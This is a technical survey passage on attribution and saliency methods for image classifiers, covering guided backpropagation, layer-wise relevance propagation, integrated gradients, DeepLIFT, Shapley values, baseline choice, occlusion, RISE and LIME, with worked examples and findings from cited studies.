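Neither map is specific to a class. The network computes its attention weights before the classifier produces any logits, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. The weights also leave out the vectors they multiply, so a patch can have a large weight but contribute a vector that doesn't change the "cat" logit.

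The gradient-weighted version of rollout deals with both problems, at least approximately. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and then combines the layers as before. The gradients differ between classes, so the maps do too, but setting negative products to zero removes evidence against a class, as in Grad-CAM.

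Jeanneret and colleagues regard attention maps as partial and insufficient cues, so they designed a different transformer. In their network, patch tokens don't attend to each other. They mix only when the network averages neighbouring two-by-two blocks to reduce the number of tokens. The classification token collects information from all the patch tokens. Its final value is the sum of one vector per token per layer, so applying the classifier to each vector gives a map whose values add up to the logit. The patches are still not fully independent, because the softmax makes each patch's weight depend on the others. The approach also can't explain a transformer already trained in the usual way.

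### Three rules for a ReLU

The second family changes how the backward pass handles each ReLU. The true gradient passes only through ReLUs whose input was positive. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, passes only positive slopes, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, applies both conditions.

The following vector contains all four combinations of signs:

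| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Slope arriving from above | 5 | −3 | 4 | −6 |
| True gradient | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first rule gives the slope of the score. For the second entry, raising the input would lower the score, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pass on a zero, which hides this effect.

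Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures of edges, fur and eyes, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that these pictures stayed almost the same whichever class they chose. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two random classes. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the true gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.

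### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues explain this with an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. They prove that, when N is large, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image for every class, while the true gradient is random noise.

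For a single small patch of the image, a filter is active if the product of its weights with the patch is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all point to the patch's side, so their average points along the patch. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its outgoing weight to the chosen class. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive outgoing weights, so the sum also points along the patch. The true gradient keeps both positive and negative weights, which are equally common, so the pattern cancels out.

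For example, suppose a patch (1, 1) has four active filters, two equal to (1, 0) and two equal to (0, 1). If their outgoing weights to "cat" are 3, −1, 3 and −4, the true gradient is (2, −1). If their weights to "dog" are −5, 3, 3 and −1, it is (−2, 2). Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights and returns (3, 3) for both classes, which is the patch multiplied by 3. The positive weights in this example were chosen to match, but in a large random network they average out to nearly the same value for every class. Putting the recovered patches back in place gives the original image.

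The filters also have to be small, because a short vector can be recovered from fewer random directions. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most a few thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. They also compared a convolutional network with 64 filters to a network whose hidden units each connect to the whole image. Guided backpropagation gave a worse picture for the second network, even with 70,000 hidden units and the image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

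DeconvNet returns noise in the simple random network because it also includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. With max-pooling added, it recovers the image much as guided backpropagation does. Max-pooling passes the backward signal only to the largest value in each small area, and that value is usually positive, so most of the inactive filters drop out. Some remain, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet's pictures.

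A trained network doesn't have random weights, so the theorem no longer applies directly. Its early filters respond mainly to edges, and later layers suppress further patterns. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result in a trained VGG-16 as partial image recovery, in which the convolutional layers determine which parts of the image remain and the class has little influence. They suggest that all the neurons in the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same picture, so mixing them in different proportions for different classes changes little. Their evidence for this is weak, because they compare the weight distributions of only two neurons, and similar distributions don't guarantee similar pictures. Their results are more persuasive. When they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed greatly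 but the guided map hardly changed.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) show that a map can recover the input image even if the network's weights don't follow a normal distribution, as long as the weights favour no direction. In a random VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring recovered the image as well as normal weights did, and weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 did much worse. With trained weights, the maps matched the input less closely, keeping the edges of a bird but losing the leaves and branches behind it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a map shows which information from the input survives in the network, rather than how much each pixel counts towards the score. On that reading, a user can learn from the missing branches that the network discarded information about them, but not why it chose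 one bird species over another.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues combined them to get fine detail for a particular class, such as the stripes of a "tiger cat". But only the coarse Grad-CAM map depends on the class, so the stripes within a marked region may be visible simply because they are strong edges.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

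Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces slopes with shares of the score. It starts with the value of the chosen logit and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each of their amounts in turn until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule makes each share proportional to what the neuron contributed in the forward pass:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj) · R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i, a_i is its output, and w_ij is the weight from it to neuron j in the layer above. The shares at each step add up to the relevance being divided, so the pixel values should add up to the logit, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes. The pixel values are therefore meant as contributions to the logit rather than sensitivities.

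If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this, for example 0.001 in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Other rules favour positive contributions. The table shows how four rules divide a relevance of 4 between two inputs that contributed 6 and −2:

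| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −2 |
| γ-rule, with positive weights increased by 25% | 5.45 | −1.45 |
| αβ-rule, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 8 | −4 |
| z⁺-rule, with positive contributions only | 4 | 0 |

The αβ-rule normalizes positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies the positive ones by α and the negative ones by −β. With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes the z⁺-rule. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that the γ-rule also approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

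In a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Its maps are about as noisy as that product, which is one reason people prefer the rules that favour positive contributions.

### How later layers lose their influence

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) show that this preference has a serious drawback. Under the z⁺-rule, passing relevance down through one layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing it through many layers multiplies it by a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this product approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the map at the bottom approaches the same pattern whatever relevance starts at the top.

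A two-by-two matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) shows how quickly the relevance vectors for two classes can converge. The vectors start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, each applying the same matrix, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which would look identical in a picture. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this because they allow relevance to cancel as well as mix.

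A real network has a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close it comes to this limit. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors, passed them down to the input and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every altered rule they tested reached at least 0.99 except LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, which uses differences from a reference input. The z⁺-rule gave nearly identical maps for a photograph explained once as a Persian cat and once as a King Charles spaniel.

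The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative slopes to zero is not a matrix multiplication. Guided backpropagation maps lose information from later layers for the reason Nie and colleagues give.

Zheng and colleagues object that maps from altered backward passes respond to some changes in the later layers. When they set most of a layer's weights to zero instead of making them random, the maps changed markedly. This result doesn't refute the theorem, which excludes some matrices with many zeros, but it shows that the insensitivity has limits. Sixt and colleagues accept that the insensitivity may do little harm where simple local patterns are enough for the prediction, and suggest signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans as an example.

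### Which versions of LRP escape

The basic rule avoids convergence because it is equivalent to the gradient times the input, but its maps are noisy. Allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. Sixt and colleagues found that the common setting α = 2 and β = 1 still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and values large enough to prevent convergence gave noisy maps.

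LRP's developers recommend using different rules for different layers, and *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) calls this best practice. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a version in which the fully connected layers use the ε-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions equally. The convolutional layers use the γ-rule, usually with γ = 0.25, and the first layer uses a separate rule for pixels, whose values have fixed limits. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, reduce γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers of VGG-16. They also dispute that tests with randomized weights can rank explanation methods.

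Sixt and colleagues tested an earlier combination, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. It helped only partly on VGG-16, where the fully connected layers could now make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker for a given class but couldn't change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer after its averaging step, the maps still converged.

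Sixt and colleagues didn't measure the γ-rule. It might do better because it keeps negative contributions and so falls outside the theorem, but the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also keeps them and still converged. A user who relies on the γ-rule should at least compare its maps for two different classes on the same image.

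## Contribution relative to a baseline

The function f = min(a + b, 1) is a simple case of saturation. It rises with a and b until their sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At a = 1 and b = 1, f is 1 and both slopes are zero, because a small change in either input leaves the sum well above 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves f at 1, because the other input is still 1, and f falls to 0 only when both are set to 0.

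Image networks saturate in a similar way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee gradually faded from a baseline image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose early and had levelled off by the time the photograph was complete.

A map of slopes would assign zero to both a and b, as would a map made by removing one input at a time. Yet a and b together raised the score from 0 to 1. Since they play the same role, it is natural to credit each with 1/2. To do this, a method has to consider how the score changes between a baseline, here a = 0 and b = 0, and the input.

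### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i, gives each feature 0 at the saturated point, because it multiplies 1 by a slope of zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaced the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. They called the result integrated gradients:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

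α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the line consists of the points (α, α). Both slopes are 1 up to α = 1/2 and 0 after that, so each slope averages 1/2 and each feature contributes 1/2.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the slopes are 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each feature gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the total with the difference in score and adding points if the two differ.

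The method also revealed a design fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms of the same molecule received identical contributions although they had different neighbours. The network didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so it couldn't distinguish these atoms.

### DeepLIFT and its relatives

DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues, needs one backward pass instead of dozens. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the input and output of every ReLU. In the backward pass, it replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what went into it.

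A network can compute min(a + b, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b each go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's slope at the input is zero, but the ratio of its change in output to its change in input is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The minus sign before the ReLU cancels the one before each feature, so a and b each contribute 1/2.

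Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule of LRP has the same form as gradient times input, but with the ratio of each unit's output to its input in place of the slope. For a ReLU, that ratio equals the slope, so the two methods give the same map in ReLU networks. The ε-rule also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the layers add no constants (biases) and every non-linear function returns zero for an input of zero. All three methods therefore give the same map in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also give this map, because scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its score by the same factor, so the gradient stays constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

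Most trained networks have biases. The small network above has one inside its ReLU, which is why gradient times input gives 0 and DeepLIFT gives 1/2.

In tests on image and text networks, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good, faster approximation to integrated gradients, but it failed in networks that multiply signals. For h = ReLU(a − 1) · ReLU(b) at a = 2 and b = 1, the score is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT credits each feature with 1, for a total of 2. The ε-rule works poorly for the sigmoid because it uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope, and the sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25.

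Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DeepLIFT's result depends on how a network computes its score. The networks ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b)) have the same output for every a and b. At a = 3 and b = 1, with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives a and b contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the slopes of the function, which are the same in both networks.

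### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The members join in every possible order, and each one's share is the average amount that the total rises when that member joins. For a prediction, the members are the features:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. In the saturated example, whichever of a and b is set to its actual value first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

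*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley. Other versions fill in the missing features with values from data. SHAP, a popular tool for tables, also does this.

The main difficulty with using the Shapley value for images is the amount of computation. A table with ten columns has 1,024 sets of features, few enough for a computer to calculate the value exactly. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in a single order already takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000 factorial orders. The calculation also runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the strangest mixtures could distort the result. However, the Shapley value needs no gradients, so it works for models built from decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

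### What the axioms guarantee

Nobody has a list of correct contributions to check a method's results against, so researchers have proposed axioms, properties that any sensible method should have.

| Axiom | Requirement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Contributions add up to S(x) − S(x′) | A user can read them as parts of a total |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero number | Saturation can't hide the only cause of a difference |
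| Dummy | A feature that the function ignores gets zero | Unused features get no credit |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same numbers | Internal wiring has no effect on the map |
| Linearity | Contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their contributions | A user can explain the parts of a combined model separately |
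| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal numbers | The order of the columns doesn't matter |

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Multiplying the slope by each small step along a path and adding up the results gives the total change in the score between the path's ends. Completeness matters most when the score is used as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also implies the sensitivity axiom, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, the whole difference in the score must be attributed to that feature.

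But completeness fixes only the total. For a score difference of 1, contributions of 10 and −9 pass as easily as 1/2 and 1/2. The other axioms rule out many such divisions, but integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all six, and they can still disagree. (A further theorem, which belongs with the question of inference, limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model.)

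### One function, four results

The function f = a · b² illustrates the disagreement. Its score is 1 at a = b = 1 and 0 at the baseline, a = b = 0.

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The slopes at the input are b² = 1 for a and 2ab = 2 for b. Along the line from the baseline to the input, they are α² and 2α², which average 1/3 and 2/3. For the Shapley value, whichever feature is added first contributes 0, because the product is still zero, and the other contributes 1. Removing either feature alone takes the score from 1 to 0.

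All four rows describe the function correctly, but they describe different changes. Gradient times input gives the effect of a small percentage change. Raising b by 1% raises the score by about 2%, and raising both features by 1% raises it by about 3%. The row adds up to 3 for this reason, not because a total is being divided between the features. Integrated gradients describe a gradual change in which both features grow together from zero, and b gets twice the credit because its slope is twice as steep along the whole path. The Shapley value describes switching the features on one at a time in a random order. Removal shows that each feature is necessary while the other is present.

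A single number per feature can't always capture the effects of removing features both individually and together. For example, if removing feature a lowers the output by 1, removing feature b lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, then contributions that match the individual removals add up to 2, not 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, the contributions match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. When features interact, someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect.

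Adding more axioms doesn't settle the matter, because plausible axioms favor different methods. Sundararajan and Najmi list proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For min(a + b, 1) at a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients give 1/4 and 3/4, as the axiom requires, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2.

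Another property, demand monotonicity, requires that if the score never falls as a feature grows, that feature's contribution never falls either. Integrated gradients can violate this. For min(a, b) with a = 1 and a zero baseline, raising b from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts b's contribution from 0.9 to 0, because a is now the smaller number and the whole score is attributed to it. Under the Shapley value, b's contribution rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and admit that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

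For many tables, the choice between Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients makes little difference. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods agree whenever the score is a sum of one-feature functions and of products in which each feature appears at most once, such as a · b. The methods disagree on a · b² because b is squared. The researchers also trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated rows from an additive formula, for which the methods should agree exactly. The contributions differed slightly because the networks only approximated the formula. The researchers recommend the Shapley value for tables, since many models for tables are built from trees.

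### What should stand for absence

Every number so far depends on the baseline. If the baseline for min(a + b, 1) is a = 1 and b = 0, both methods assign zero to each input at (1, 1), because the score is 1 at both points and there is no difference to divide.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that a user can read the contributions as parts of the score itself. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, and for photographs they suggest a black image. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully chosen alteration can have an "elephant" score of zero, but a map that used it as the baseline would partly show the microscope.

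A black baseline gives black pixels no credit, even if they make up the object, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for them. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed this in the map for a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal stayed dark. Suppose an image has one pixel and the score is 1 − x, where x = 0 is black and x = 1 is white, so darkness is evidence for the class. A black pixel then contributes 0 relative to a black baseline and 1 relative to a white one. The same factor also lets the image's own outlines show through the map, as Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021).

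A baseline of zero can be worse for tables than for images. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, a zero baseline gives that column a contribution of zero, though the value would be fatal. With a column for sex, the contributions also depend on how the values are coded. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, and a linear model has a weight of 5 on that column, the column contributes 5 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the analyst swaps the codes and adjusts the model to match, it contributes 0 for a man and −5 for a woman. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a baseline of column averages avoids this dependence on coding. The drawback is that a person of average height then gets a contribution of zero for height.

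Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on the image network Inception V4:

- The farthest valid image sets each pixel as far as possible from its actual value. No pixel disappears, but the baseline contains a great deal of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes fine detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours change little under blurring, so they get little credit, and the map favours edges and texture.
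- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels match the photograph by chance and leave gaps in the map.
- Averaging the maps from many baselines fills these gaps. When the baselines are training images, the method has the name expected gradients. It keeps completeness, with the average baseline score in place of a single one, but needs more samples before the totals settle.

Maps made with different baselines differed visibly, and Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which baseline was best. They tested the maps by altering the top-ranked pixels of 1,000 photographs. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test altered pixels by blurring them, but part of its success may come from the baseline and the test both using blur to represent missing information.

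### The constant-shift example

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) criticized baselines in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second network with the same weights for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The shift m is therefore −1 for every pixel. If a first-layer unit has weights w and bias b in the first network, its bias in the second is b − wᵀm, which cancels the shift. Both networks have the same slopes and the same output for every digit.

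Suppose the score for a single pixel is 3x in the first network and 3x + 3 in the second. A white pixel has x = 1 in the first network's encoding and x = 0 in the second's, so gradient times input gives it 3 in the first and 0 in the second. A black pixel has x = 0 and x = −1, so it gets 0 and −3. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline change in the same way. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks.

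Kindermans and colleagues then solved for the shift m that would make gradient times input look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited m to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The outline of the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit, and also in the integrated gradients with a zero or a black baseline.

The reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. In the second encoding zero means white, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a white page instead of a black one, and we should expect a different map. Sundararajan and Najmi make this an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires contributions to stay the same when a temperature column and its baseline are both converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Kindermans and colleagues' own results fit this reply. When they defined the black baseline as the lowest pixel value in the data, the baseline moved from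 0 to −1 with the encoding, and the maps for the uniform shift were identical.

That definition failed for the cat because the cat's shift differs from pixel to pixel, while the lowest value in the data is one number. Shifting each pixel of the baseline by the same amount as the corresponding input pixel would have worked. If S₂(x + m) = S₁(x), then the line from x′ + m to x + m has the same slopes and differences as the line from x′ to x, for any m. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, also argues for moving the baseline, but reports that doing so restored the map only for uniform shifts and not for a cross-shaped one. The algebra contradicts that result, so the failure probably comes from how the experiment applied the shift.

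The example therefore shows that it is a mistake to use a zero baseline without checking what zero represents, but it doesn't refute integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues encoded black as −1 and white as 1 in their digit experiments, so their zero baseline was mid-grey. Integrated gradients then gave strong credit to the empty space in the middle of a handwritten 0. With a black baseline, those background pixels would have received no credit.

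### Newer baselines and paths

Defining absence by a network's output avoids having to guess which input represents it. Tan searches for the input that gives the most even class probabilities, and so the maximum entropy. On small artificial tables whose relevant columns were known, baselines near this input came closest to the correct answer. For photographs, searching all possible pixel values could produce a strange image of the kind Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. *FRInGe* (2026) also defines its reference point in the space of predictions rather than the space of images.

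Other recent work chooses the baseline to fit a practical question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains networks that detect tumours in microscope slides by processing each slide as a collection of small patches. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from slides without one. The map then shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know than how it differs from a vector of zeros. The average patch was a poor baseline because it resembled whichever class was more common.

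Higgs and colleagues see an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear what the comparison is. For their weather-like Lorenz system, they used the average state as the baseline. All three variables then had little importance near the centre of the system's orbit, where the state is close to that average. They caution that in systems with many variables, the average state may never occur.

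The path between baseline and input is a separate choice. For f = a · b², raising a first and then b gives all the credit to b, because a has no effect while b is zero. Raising b first gives all the credit to a. The total is 1 either way, and the Shapley value averages each feature's credit over the two paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a straight path from a zero baseline can begin far from the training data, where training did not constrain the slopes. A dim, half-faded photograph is one such input, and the model's slopes there count as much as those near the full photograph.

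*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the network and changes the least important pixels first, which reduced noise outside the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path that introduces coarse structure before fine detail. It compares the three paths on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, using DiffID, which inserts and deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and gives better maps higher values.

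| Path | Zero baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the straight-line path, changing the baseline from zero to a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the result. The choice of baseline affected the spectral path much less. The spectral path scored highest with two of the three baselines, but the guided path did slightly better with the average colour. For users of ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the zero baseline gave most of the improvement without a new method. The ranking still depends on what replaces deleted pixels in the test, which is itself a choice of baseline.

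## Removing parts of an image and watching the score

Covering part of an image and running the model again is a direct way to test whether that part matters. Methods that do this need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model that has no gradients or that users can reach only through a web service. Most track a class's probability instead of its logit, so a drop can also come from another class's logit rising.

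### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. These values form an occlusion map, in which low values show where covering the image reduced the probability most. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable class became "tennis ball", because the ball was still visible. In another, the strongest channel in a late layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended more on the wheel. A strong response to a feature inside the network is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on that feature.

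The network runs once for each position of the square. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square 64 pixels wide that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 21 positions in each direction, so the map takes 441 runs.

The size of the square can change which parts of the image appear important. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog whenever at least one eye is visible. A small square covers only one eye at a time, so the probability never falls and the eyes look irrelevant. A square large enough to cover both eyes makes the probability drop sharply, but the map then can't distinguish the eyes from the nose between them.

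### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once, at random. A mask M has a value for every pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (unchanged), and multiplying the image I by the mask gives the altered copy. The map value of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

where N is the number of masks, f is the class's probability and E[M] is the average value of a mask at a pixel. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this estimates the mean probability over the copies in which λ is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also describes it.

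Hiding each pixel independently would allow 2^50,176 different masks, far too many to sample well, and the specks could change the output erratically. Each mask therefore starts as a 7 by 7 grid with half the cells hidden on average. The computer enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some maps were still noisy, especially when objects in the image differed in size.

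In a photograph of several sheep, a ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. The same procedure works for any model that returns a number, and it was also used to find the pixels that contributed to the word "horse" in an automatic caption.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For an image, it works as follows:

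1. A segmentation program divides the image into d superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. The computer makes many copies of the image and paints a random set of superpixels grey in each. A list z of ones and zeros records which superpixels are still visible.
3. The classifier returns a probability f for each copy.
4. Each copy receives the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
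5. The computer finds the constant b and the coefficients w_k that minimise Σ π · (f − b − Σ w_k z_k)².

The coefficient w_k estimates how much the probability rises when superpixel k is visible, and every pixel in that superpixel gets this value. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a few superpixels (ten in their image example) using a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. For tables, LIME samples column values instead of hiding superpixels.

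In one example, the Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the superpixels with positive coefficients for "electric guitar" suggested that the fretboard caused the mistake. Producing one explanation took about ten minutes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the software's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

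A linear fit can be poor if the effect of one superpixel depends on others. Some behaviour also cannot be explained by the presence or absence of superpixels, however they are chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" based on the sepia tone of the whole image.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) found that the choice between the RISE and LIME formulas matters little if there are enough masks, even though the formulas look very different. The study compared more than 300 combinations of settings on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its measure compares removing the lowest-ranked pixels first with removing the highest-ranked first, and a larger difference is better. With 50 random masks, RISE's formula averaged 16.0% and a LIME fit without distance weights averaged 6.8%. With 400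 masks, the averages were 22.9% and 24.1%, and with 4,000 or 8,000 they were 25.6% and 25.8%.

LIME failed at 50 masks because its fit has 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 regions plus a constant, so 50 runs leave none to average out the noise. Going from 400 runs to several thousand took at least ten times as much computing for a gain of two or three points.

### How the regions shape the map

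Pihlgren and Främling found that the way the image was divided had a much larger effect than the formula. A superpixel map can't show anything smaller than a superpixel, and the borders come from colours in the image, not from the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that noise in the image can move these borders and so change which areas LIME marks. It addresses this by letting the user draw the regions.

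In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) show that the standard regions can fail badly. They explained a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into 16 types. Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals the type, and earlier researchers had found that covering the codes substantially lowers such classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents, once with superpixels from the common program SLIC and once with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

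With text boxes, the code ranked first in 15 documents. With SLIC, it reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tended to merge the small code with the blank paper around it, which diluted the code's effect. An analyst who used the standard software would probably have missed the shortcut. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because it covers only documents where the code ranked first with them.

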